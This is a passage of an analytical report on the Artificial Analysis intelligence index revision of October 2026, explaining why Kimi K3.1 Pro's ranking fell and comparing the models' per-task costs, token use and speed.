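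## The revised index of 27 October 2026 and the ranking since

Artificial Analysis announced version 5 of its index four days after Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Kimi's score dropped by 9 points, GPT-6 Astra's rose by 4, and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed first with the same score.

| Model | v4.3.2 | v5 | Gap to Kimi on v4.3.2 | Gap to Kimi on v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | +3 | +12 |
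| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | −2 | +11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 | −2 | +4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 | | |

Only the gaps between models are worth comparing across the two versions of the index, and it is a coincidence that Opus scored 58 on both. On v5, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places and Argon came sixth, so Kimi ranked seventh at best, down from fourth.

### What changed in version 5

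| Test | Weight in v4.3.2 | Weight in v5 | Private questions or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | | 15% | No |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 15% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience (v1.1 in v5) | 15% | 15% | Yes |
| CritPt (hard subset of v2 in v5) | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Diamond in v5) | 10% | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 10% | No |
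| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 5% | No |
| GDPval-AA | 10% | | No |
| SciCode | 10% | | No |
| AA-LCR | 5% | | No |

To add the two new tests, Artificial Analysis removed three public ones and halved the weight of a fourth. It split the freed weight equally between FrontierCode, which is private, and Terminal-Bench-Science, which is public. The private share of the index therefore rose from 45% to 60%, becoming a majority for the first time. The public share fell from 55% to 40%, so 杨 overstated the change in writing that v5 swapped most of the public questions for private ones.

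The index also gave more weight to tests that use tools. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* marks six of the nine tests as using them, and those six make up 70% of the weight, up from 40% in v4.3.2. Ten points of the increase come from CritPt, which now lets models run Python. Kimi had improved most at work with tools, so one might have expected the change to help it.

As in the earlier revisions, Artificial Analysis wanted an index that was harder to game and left the best models room to improve. The highest score on any v5 test is Argon's 78% on AutomationBench-AA.

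Artificial Analysis did not start work on v5 in response to Kimi, though the timing looks awkward for Moonshot. When Artificial Analysis announced v4.2 on 4 September, it said it had been planning and building parts of v5 for months and had held back updates to keep the index stable while companies were launching major models. Its first results page for Kimi already listed Terminal-Bench-Science and an older version of FrontierCode as new tests outside the index. It may therefore have seen some of Kimi's weak results before it settled the v5 weights, but there is no sign that they influenced its choice.

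### Where the 12 points come from

Weighting the differences in test scores, as before, divides the gap among the tests. Positive numbers favour the rival.

| Test | Weight | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Effect | GPT-6 Astra | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 34% | 59% | +3.75 | 63% | +4.35 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 37% | 68% | +3.10 | 64% | +2.70 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 25.5% | 46% | +3.08 | 42% | +2.48 |
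| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 45% | 61% | +1.60 | 72% | +2.70 |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 31% | 26% | −0.25 | 33.2% | +0.11 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 73% | 70% | −0.15 | 68.5% | −0.23 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 67% | below 67% | in the remainder | 59.1% | −0.79 |
| Remainder (by subtraction) | | | | +0.9 | | −0.3 |
| Total | | | | +12 | | +11 |

Four tests account for 11.5 of the 12 points between Kimi and Opus. The same four put Astra 12.2 points ahead of Kimi, but Kimi's higher scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA reduce that gap by about one point. Astra's 72% on CritPt comes from a run at high effort instead of max, so the 2.7 points in that row are approximate. The two remainders, which cover AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience (plus Terminal-Bench 4.0 for Opus), are small enough to be rounding error.

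Argon's 4-point lead, which the coding and automation tests don't explain, must come mainly from science, factual knowledge and AA-Briefcase.

The revised index is also noisier than the old one, because it puts more weight on tests with few tasks. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 and the hard subset of CritPt has 40. At Kimi's scores, counting one attempt per task, the four smallest tests that report percentages and carry at least 10% of the weight give the index a standard error of

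√(0.85² + 0.79² + 0.58² + 0.57²) = 1.4 points

where the terms stand for Terminal-Bench-Science, CritPt, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode. The same kind of estimate for v4.3.2 was 0.9. The margin of error for the gap between two models is now about ±3.9 points if their results are unrelated and ±2.1 if the task-by-task correlation is 0.7. Kimi's deficits to Opus and Astra are several times larger than the smaller margin and about three times the larger one. Its 4-point deficit to Argon is roughly equal to the larger margin, so Argon is probably ahead, but less certainly. Opus's 1-point lead over Astra means nothing.

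### Why the gap widened

The gap between Kimi and Opus grew by 9 points from one version of the index to the next. The two new tests added 6.8 points, the new version of Humanity's Last Exam added 2.2, and the new version of CritPt added 0.9. Halving the weight of GDP.pdf, on which Kimi beats Opus, added a quarter of a point. These changes total about 10 points, and rounding or the other revisions can account for the excess.

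One possible explanation is that Moonshot trained its model towards public tests, and that an index with more private questions exposed this. Some general evidence supports this. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found the open ones 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, presumes that the leading Chinese developers of open models focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American labs, because they want to appear close behind them. But he calls it naive to attribute their results to overfitting alone, and considers the models strong.

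Kimi trails by more on public tests than on private ones, the opposite of what we would expect if training towards public tests were the whole cause. The public tests make up 40% of v5 and contribute about 6.5 points to the gap with Opus, a weighted average deficit of 16 percentage points per test. The private tests make up 60% and contribute about 5.5 points, an average deficit of 9. Against Astra, the average deficits are 16 on public tests and 8 on private ones. Kimi beats both rivals on the private AutomationBench-AA and does very badly on the public Terminal-Bench-Science, a test Moonshot knew and included in its own launch results.

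This comparison is limited because a private test prevents a developer from training on the exact questions, but not on similar ones. Anyone who knows that AutomationBench simulates Gmail and Salesforce can build practice tasks with simulated email and sales software. Good results on a private test are therefore stronger evidence against memorised answers than against training aimed at the test. Kimi also does better on the four tests that v5 kept unchanged than on those v5 added or replaced, as it would if Moonshot had prepared for the old index. But K3 already held second place on the private AA-Briefcase in July, before the index included that test.

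A real weakness in science and knowledge explains more. Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond and CritPt account for 8.5 of the 12 points. The weakness was visible before v5, when the older versions of Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt accounted for 1.6 points of Opus's 3-point lead on v4.3.2. Terminal-Bench-Science and the new versions separate Kimi from the leaders much more than the tests they replaced. This mattered more than the change in weight, because the science tests and Humanity's Last Exam rose only from 30% to 35% of the index, if SciCode counts as a science test.

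Some of the widening affects all models. Artificial Analysis tested several models at different effort settings and found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 29 points from low to max effort on v5, up from 20 on v4.3. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gain doubled from 10 points to 20. The settings change how long a model works but not what it was trained on, so contamination can't explain the increase. The new tests spread results further apart, perhaps because they reward long work. But if that had doubled every gap, Kimi would trail Opus by 6 points instead of 12. A wider spread also can't turn Kimi's 2-point lead over Astra into an 11-point deficit.

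Removing GDPval-AA, on which Kimi ranked third, made almost no difference to its gap with Opus. Kimi's rating of 1,846 and Opus's of 1,866 convert to 67.3 and 68.3 out of 100. If v5 had kept the test at 10% and reduced all the other weights proportionally, Opus would have scored 59.0 and Kimi 48.1, a gap of about 11 points. Kimi may have lost more relative to Astra and Argon, which it beat on GDPval-AA, but a 100-point Elo lead over either would have contributed only half an index point.

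That leaves FrontierCode, which accounts for 3.1 points of the gap with Opus. It is a coding test, so weakness in science can't explain the deficit, and it is the only large deficit for which training towards public tests remains a serious possible explanation. The result is equally consistent with K3.1 Pro writing code that works but that a maintainer would reject. Training towards public tests could therefore plausibly account for about a quarter of the gap, while most of the rest reflects a difference in ability that the old index measured poorly.

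### The ranking in December 2026

By November, Artificial Analysis had updated the index to version 5.0.1, with the same nine tests, and several new models had overtaken the October leaders.

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | about 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 |
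| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 to 47 |

The score of 65 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and the other proprietary models' scores come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November. The latter puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, hence the "about". Opus 5.5 had gained a point since October without a new release, so a one-point difference between two dates is weak evidence of a change in the model.

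Kimi's range comes from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (4 December 2026). The article puts Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, which was correct in October but leaves out Fable 5.2. Kimi is now 18 or 19 points behind first place. At least six models were ahead of it in October and four more are now ahead too, so Kimi is 11th at best unless the patch changed the order.

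The newest models do best on the benchmarks where Kimi is weakest. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Terminal-Bench-Science, and Fable 5.2 leads CritPt and HLE-Diamond. Kimi has a large lead among open-weight models, however. In October, the best alternatives with weights already available were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, which both scored 32, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the best score of any downloadable model rose by 14 points.

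### Arguments about composite indexes

A model that drops from fourth place to seventh or lower without changing gives critics of composite indexes a good example. In a post on Interconnects AI about an earlier chart of this index, Lambert objected that it squeezes too many error bars, stories and weaknesses into one number. Lambert accepted that such numbers will inform policy and help people follow broad trends, but thought they captured the frontier of AI poorly.

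Reporting several scores instead of one answers part of this objection. Raschka's gallery lists separate scores for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability beside each model's official total. By the same calculation, Kimi scores about 42 for coding and 38 for science, while Astra scores about 49 and 67. These scores are more useful than their totals of 46 and 57 to someone who needs a model for coding but not for physics. Raschka treats the total as a broad check on a new release, and warns that you can't tell from a difference in score which design choice caused it.

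Separate scores still depend on someone's choice of tests. The day after v5 came out, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing here means making repeated changes to raise a score. It costs a lot of money, but developers know how to do it. Lambert thinks there is no comparably clear method for creating meaningful tests at the frontier, and that people underestimate how hard independent evaluation is.

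Other testers choose differently and get a different order. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis built a benchmark called GDPx from 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law, quantitative trading and AI research itself. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they find it bad at software engineering, whereas Artificial Analysis puts Fable 5.2 first. Kan and colleagues criticise tests that pick fields by their share of the economy, such as GDPval, the source of the GDPval-AA tasks. They argue that AI will affect some fields far more than others, so a measure of frontier progress should concentrate on those. That is a reasonable aim, but it differs from that of an index meant to reflect what people use AI for today.

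The best argument for revising an index is that no fixed set of tests stays informative for long. According to SemiAnalysis, every benchmark is designed to separate the models of its day, but developers then improve their scores until nearly every strong model does well, and people stop paying attention to it. An index that never changed would eventually show all the leading models tied near 100. On this view, the change in Kimi's position is a side effect of keeping the index useful.

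Other evidence suggests that rankings are fairly robust overall. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one quality scale to measure how fast AI prices fall after adjusting for quality. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with an agreement of 0.998 out of 1. But it changed the distances between models enough to shift the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a total estimated fall of 0.73 (about 52% a year).

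Kimi's results fit that finding only in part. It was the best open-weight model on both versions of the index, and its distance from the leader quadrupled. But its position relative to Astra and Argon changed, because the leading models are so close together that a different set of tests can reorder them. Zhu's figure covers a much wider range of models, most of them far enough apart that the choice of tests doesn't affect their order.

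Once the new tests are included, however, the choice of weights matters less than it may seem. In an index made up only of Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Kimi leads Astra by 8 points, and Terminal-Bench-Science, on which it trails by 29, Kimi would come out ahead only if the first test had at least 79% of the weight. A buyer could have good reasons for such weights, but the index would then mostly measure performance on one specialized kind of work.

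### The Progress Index and the 93 days

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 when it came out on 1 September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026), but 53 on v4.3 later that month. To avoid such breaks, Artificial Analysis launched v5 with a separate Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one continuous scale.

Such a scale is possible because some models have taken both old and new tests. A common method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test at the same time. In its simplest form,

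expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

If an old test has a difficulty of 0 and a new one a difficulty of 3, a model with an ability of 2 should score 88% on the old test and 27% on the new one. Results from models that took both tests show how much harder the new one is. A recent model that took only the new test and scored 50% then gets an ability of 3, and an old model that took only the old test and scored 50% gets 0, so the two can be compared although they have no test in common. Artificial Analysis may use a different formula, but any scale of this kind needs overlapping results to connect the periods. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also combines many benchmarks to put models that took different tests on one scale.

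On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) converted such scores into time lags. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the date its weights became public to the date of the first publicly available proprietary model that scored at least as high. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that model is Claude Fable 5.1.

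Three different lags follow from this, depending on the end date:

| Counted from 1 September to | Lag |
|---|---|
| 23 October, when Moonshot made Kimi available as a service | 52 days |
| 4 November, when it released the weights | 64 days |
| 3 December, when Raschka published the article | 93 days |

The last number has attracted the most attention. It counts the days from when a proprietary American model first reached Kimi's level to 3 December, and it grows by one every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. EconoTimes misread it, reporting that Kimi had reached that level "within 93 days", when Kimi took 64 days at most.

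A lag of 64 days is short by recent standards. Raschka gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, which came out on 1 December and is now the best American open-weight model. Using its own index, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026.

The method is rather coarse, because record scores rise in steps. Kimi's lag would be the same whether it had just passed the previous record or exactly equalled Fable 5.1. If it had scored slightly higher than Fable 5.1, it would have been compared with a later model and the lag would have been shorter. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer.

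A lag in days can also obscure how far ahead the leaders are. Ergo scores 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days before Raschka's article. By this measure Ergo is 84 days behind Kimi and Kimi is 93 days behind the frontier, but the first gap is 14 points and the second is 31. The best proprietary models improved faster in the autumn than in the summer, so each day of lag now corresponds to more points.

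Kimi matched the overall score of Fable 5.1, the September leader, by being much better at the command line. It scores 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 52% for Fable 5.1. Kimi is still far behind on expert questions, with 37% on HLE-Diamond to Fable 5.1's 60%.

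## What the scores cost in money, tokens and time

Artificial Analysis ranks most of the leading models at their highest effort setting, regardless of cost. On v5 of the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $3.68 per task, a little over a third of what Claude Opus 5.5 costs. But GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model with the same token prices as Kimi, costs $1.27 per task and scores 9 points higher.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per task, v4.3 or v4.3.2 | Cost per task, v5 | Score, v5 |
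|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | | $1.27 | 55 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | $2.11 | $3.68 | 46 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro Highspeed | $4 / $20 | | $4.42 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | $3.26 | $6.24 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $5.98 | $10.04 | 58 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | | $0.96 to $13.04 | 50 |

Argon's cost is given as a range because Artificial Analysis gives no figure for it. The range, $0.96 to $13.04, covers the ten highest-scoring models, which include Argon.

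### From a token price to the cost of a task

API customers pay one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher one for the tokens it generates (output), including its reasoning. Kimi costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Input still cached from a recent request costs $0.20 per million tokens.

Artificial Analysis multiplies these prices by the tokens a model used, and averages the result over the index:

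cost per task = Σ (weight of test × cost of running the test / number of tasks in it)

The weights affect the average cost per task because some tests have much longer tasks than others. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 short questions and AA-Briefcase has 91 long projects, but each makes up 15% of v5. If a question cost 2 cents and a project $10, the average over all 3,091 tasks would be 31 cents, but weighting the two tests equally would raise it to $5.01. A few long agentic tests can therefore account for most of a model's cost per task.

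In those tests, reading can cost more than writing. Suppose a model takes 100 steps and writes 1,000 tokens in each. At Kimi's prices, the output costs $1.00. But before each step the model also rereads everything it has written so far, for a total of 4.95 million input tokens. Those would cost $9.90 at full price, or $1.17 if the service caches each token after the first read and charges less to read it again. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar*, which compares chips by replaying real coding sessions, also finds that most of each request comes from the cache.

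The older Kimi K3 shows the same pattern. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (max)とClaude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, it generated 48,000 output tokens per task on v4.3, including 32,000 reasoning tokens. At $15 per million tokens, that output cost $0.72, only about a third of K3's $2.00 per task.

By default, Moonshot keeps cached input for five minutes, according to Kimi's *Model Pricing*. If a program takes longer than that to compile, the next step may lose the discount and cost full price. Customers can pay to keep the input cached for an hour, but Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) puts the price of doing so at $4 per million tokens, twice the normal input price.

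### A lower price but not a cheaper task

Moonshot cut all three of its token prices by a third between K3 and K3.1 Pro, but the cost per task still rose slightly. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* lists $2.00 for K3 on v4.3, and K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 on v4.3.2. At the new prices, K3's token use would have cost $1.33 per task. K3.1 Pro must therefore have used about 58% more tokens per task, weighted by token price and test weight, unless less of its input came from the cache.

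The total number of output tokens doesn't show this. K3.1 Pro generated 150 million on the whole index, slightly fewer than K3's 161 million. That total includes all the tokens from thousands of short questions, so it can fall even if the model works much longer on the few most expensive tasks. K3.1 Pro's biggest gains came on long agentic tasks, and extra work on those tasks is the most likely reason for the higher cost.

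K3.1 Pro doesn't seem to use more text than Opus, although Artificial Analysis calls it "very verbose" because the median model generated only 87 million tokens. Many of the models in that comparison are much weaker. Opus's token prices are twice Kimi's and its cost per task on v5 is 2.7 times as high, so Opus used about 36% more tokens. Solvimon notes that recent Claude models split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than earlier ones did. If Opus also splits text into roughly 30% more tokens than Kimi does, the two models read and write about the same amount of text.

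Costs, like scores, are comparable only within one version of the index. In July, Artificial Analysis measured $0.94 per task for K3 on v4.1, less than half the later figure, at the same token prices. The formula may have changed too. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the measure in June, it defined it as total cost divided by the number of tasks and didn't mention weights. From v4.3.2 to v5, the cost rose by 74% for Kimi and 68% for Opus, probably because v5 gives more weight to long tasks with tools. Small changes in cost mean little, because Artificial Analysis combines the token counts with live measurements of how much input comes from the cache.

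### Kimi against GPT-6.1 Sol

Kimi and GPT-6.1 Sol have the same list prices, as Willison pointed out on launch day, but Kimi costs 2.9 times as much per task. Differences in how the two companies charge for cached input may explain some of the gap, but most of it must come from Kimi using more tokens.

In October, a buyer could still argue that Kimi's better results justified its higher price. 송 (2026), writing for the Korean news site Wikitree, cites a score of 52 for Sol on the old index, 3 points below Kimi. On v5, Sol is cheaper and better overall. Kimi is still cheap compared with Opus and Astra, but no longer cheap for its score. The newer GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 at the same token prices.

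Discounts for work that can wait don't help Kimi either. Moonshot takes 40% off for batch jobs, while OpenAI and Anthropic take off 50%.

Kimi can still be the better buy for some jobs. According to Solvimon, OpenAI doubles its input price for requests above 272,000 tokens, while Moonshot charges the same rate up to the full million tokens. Kimi also has the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so someone who mainly needs a model for command-line work might accept the higher cost.

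### Comparing the models at equal cost

Opus 5.5 leads v5 with 58 points at max effort, at a cost of $10.04 per task. At low effort it costs $0.98 per task and scores 35, 11 points below Kimi and one below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at max. Whether Opus beats Kimi depends on the effort setting, and a ranking at maximum effort favours models whose scores rise when much more is spent per task.

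A fairer test would give each model the same budget. Opus's score at Kimi's $3.68 per task has to be estimated from its two known results. If its score rose in a straight line with cost, it would be 42. If each doubling of cost added the same number of points (6.9, to fit both results), it would be 48. The second assumption is more realistic because extra effort usually brings diminishing gains. Kimi's 46 is between these estimates, so most or all of Opus's 12-point lead would disappear at equal cost.

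Astra would probably still score higher than Kimi at $3.68. It scores 57 at $6.24, and would lose about 5 points at the lower cost if its score fell at the same rate as Opus's. Its score would have to fall twice as fast to reach Kimi's level. That seems unlikely, because in September Artificial Analysis found that no other model matched any of Astra's five effort settings at a lower cost.

GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.27 per attempt at its highest setting. A user could run it almost three times for the price of one Kimi attempt and keep the best result.

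Kimi K3.1 Pro also has lower effort settings, but Artificial Analysis lists only one result for the standard version. K3's results suggest that lowering the effort saves less than it does with Opus. K3 cost $1.15 at low effort on v4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, so the lowest setting saved 43%, compared with 90% for Opus on v5. At low effort on v5, K3 costs $2.37 and scores 17, while Opus costs less than half as much and scores twice as high, although its tokens are a third more expensive.

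The price of the tokens is also only part of what a task costs a company, because someone has to check the result. If an attempt costs c, checking it costs h and a share p of attempts succeed, then

cost per usable result = (c + h) / p

If we crudely treat the v5 scores as success rates and assume checking is free, a usable result costs $8.00 with Kimi and $17.31 with Opus. The two models cost the same per usable result when checking costs about $21 per attempt. Above that, Opus is cheaper because it needs fewer attempts, and so fewer checks, per usable result. The gap in token costs may therefore not matter much for work that takes a professional half an hour to review.

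### Speed and the Highspeed version

Kimi K3.1 Pro generated 77 tokens per second at launch, slightly below the average of 81, and a later measurement gave 73. This is noticeable on long tasks. On v5, Artificial Analysis puts the average time per task at 38.6 minutes. In its tests of Moonshot's service, answers began after 154 seconds, most of which was spent reasoning. The tests also found that 5.4% of requests failed, so an agent would have to repeat about five in every 100.

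For the Highspeed version, Moonshot AI advertises two to three times the standard speed, and the independent figure of 16.3 minutes per task agrees.

Input and output tokens cost twice as much in Highspeed, but the cost per task is only 20% higher. Cached input, which an agent uses in large amounts, costs $0.20 in both versions. The unchanged cache price would fully explain the small increase only if cached input made up 80% of the standard version's cost, so Highspeed may also have used fewer tokens or had more of its input cached. It saves 22 minutes per task for an extra 74 cents, which is a good deal if a person is waiting for the result.

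Highspeed saves a smaller share of the total time when the model has to wait for other programs. Franzen warns that faster generation doesn't speed up tools, builds and tests, and Artificial Analysis calculates its times from output tokens and speed alone. If a task also needs 20 minutes of compiling and testing, Highspeed cuts the total from 59 minutes to 36, which makes it 1.6 times as fast instead of 2.4.

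### Other hosts and private hardware

Moonshot released the model's weights, so any company with enough hardware can offer it within the terms of the licence. K3 shows roughly how far competition can lower the price. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 11 providers for K3. The cheapest, Makora, charges $1.72 per million tokens for a mix of seven parts cached input, two parts new input and one part output. That is about a quarter less than the $2.31 Moonshot charges for the same mix. The same discount would bring K3.1 Pro down to about $2.74 per task, still more than twice the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol.

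CloudPrice's *moonshot kimi k3* lists K3.1 Pro at $0.24 for input and $8.40 for output. The output price is 16% below Moonshot's, which is plausible. The input price is so close to Moonshot's cached rate that it may be for cached input. The two prices may also come from different hosts.

A cheaper host may also serve a slightly worse model, for example because it has compressed the weights more. Artificial Analysis checks for this by running the same questions on each host and comparing the results with those from a reference version.

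A company that runs the model itself needs a lot of hardware. According to 问舟, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to 4 bits per parameter. That would fill five chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each, and the text the model is processing takes up more. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (chips built for AI) for K3, which is the same size.

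Renting 64 accelerators at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost $4,608 a day, enough to buy about 1,250 index tasks through Moonshot's API. At that API's speed, a company would need to run about 34 sessions day and night to break even. Few organisations have that much work for one model, so most users will save money by paying a host.

Some users may still want their own copy of the model, for instance to keep confidential data in-house or to avoid losing access. Moonshot plans to retire all its K2 models from the API by the end of December 2026, but anyone who has downloaded their weights can keep using them.
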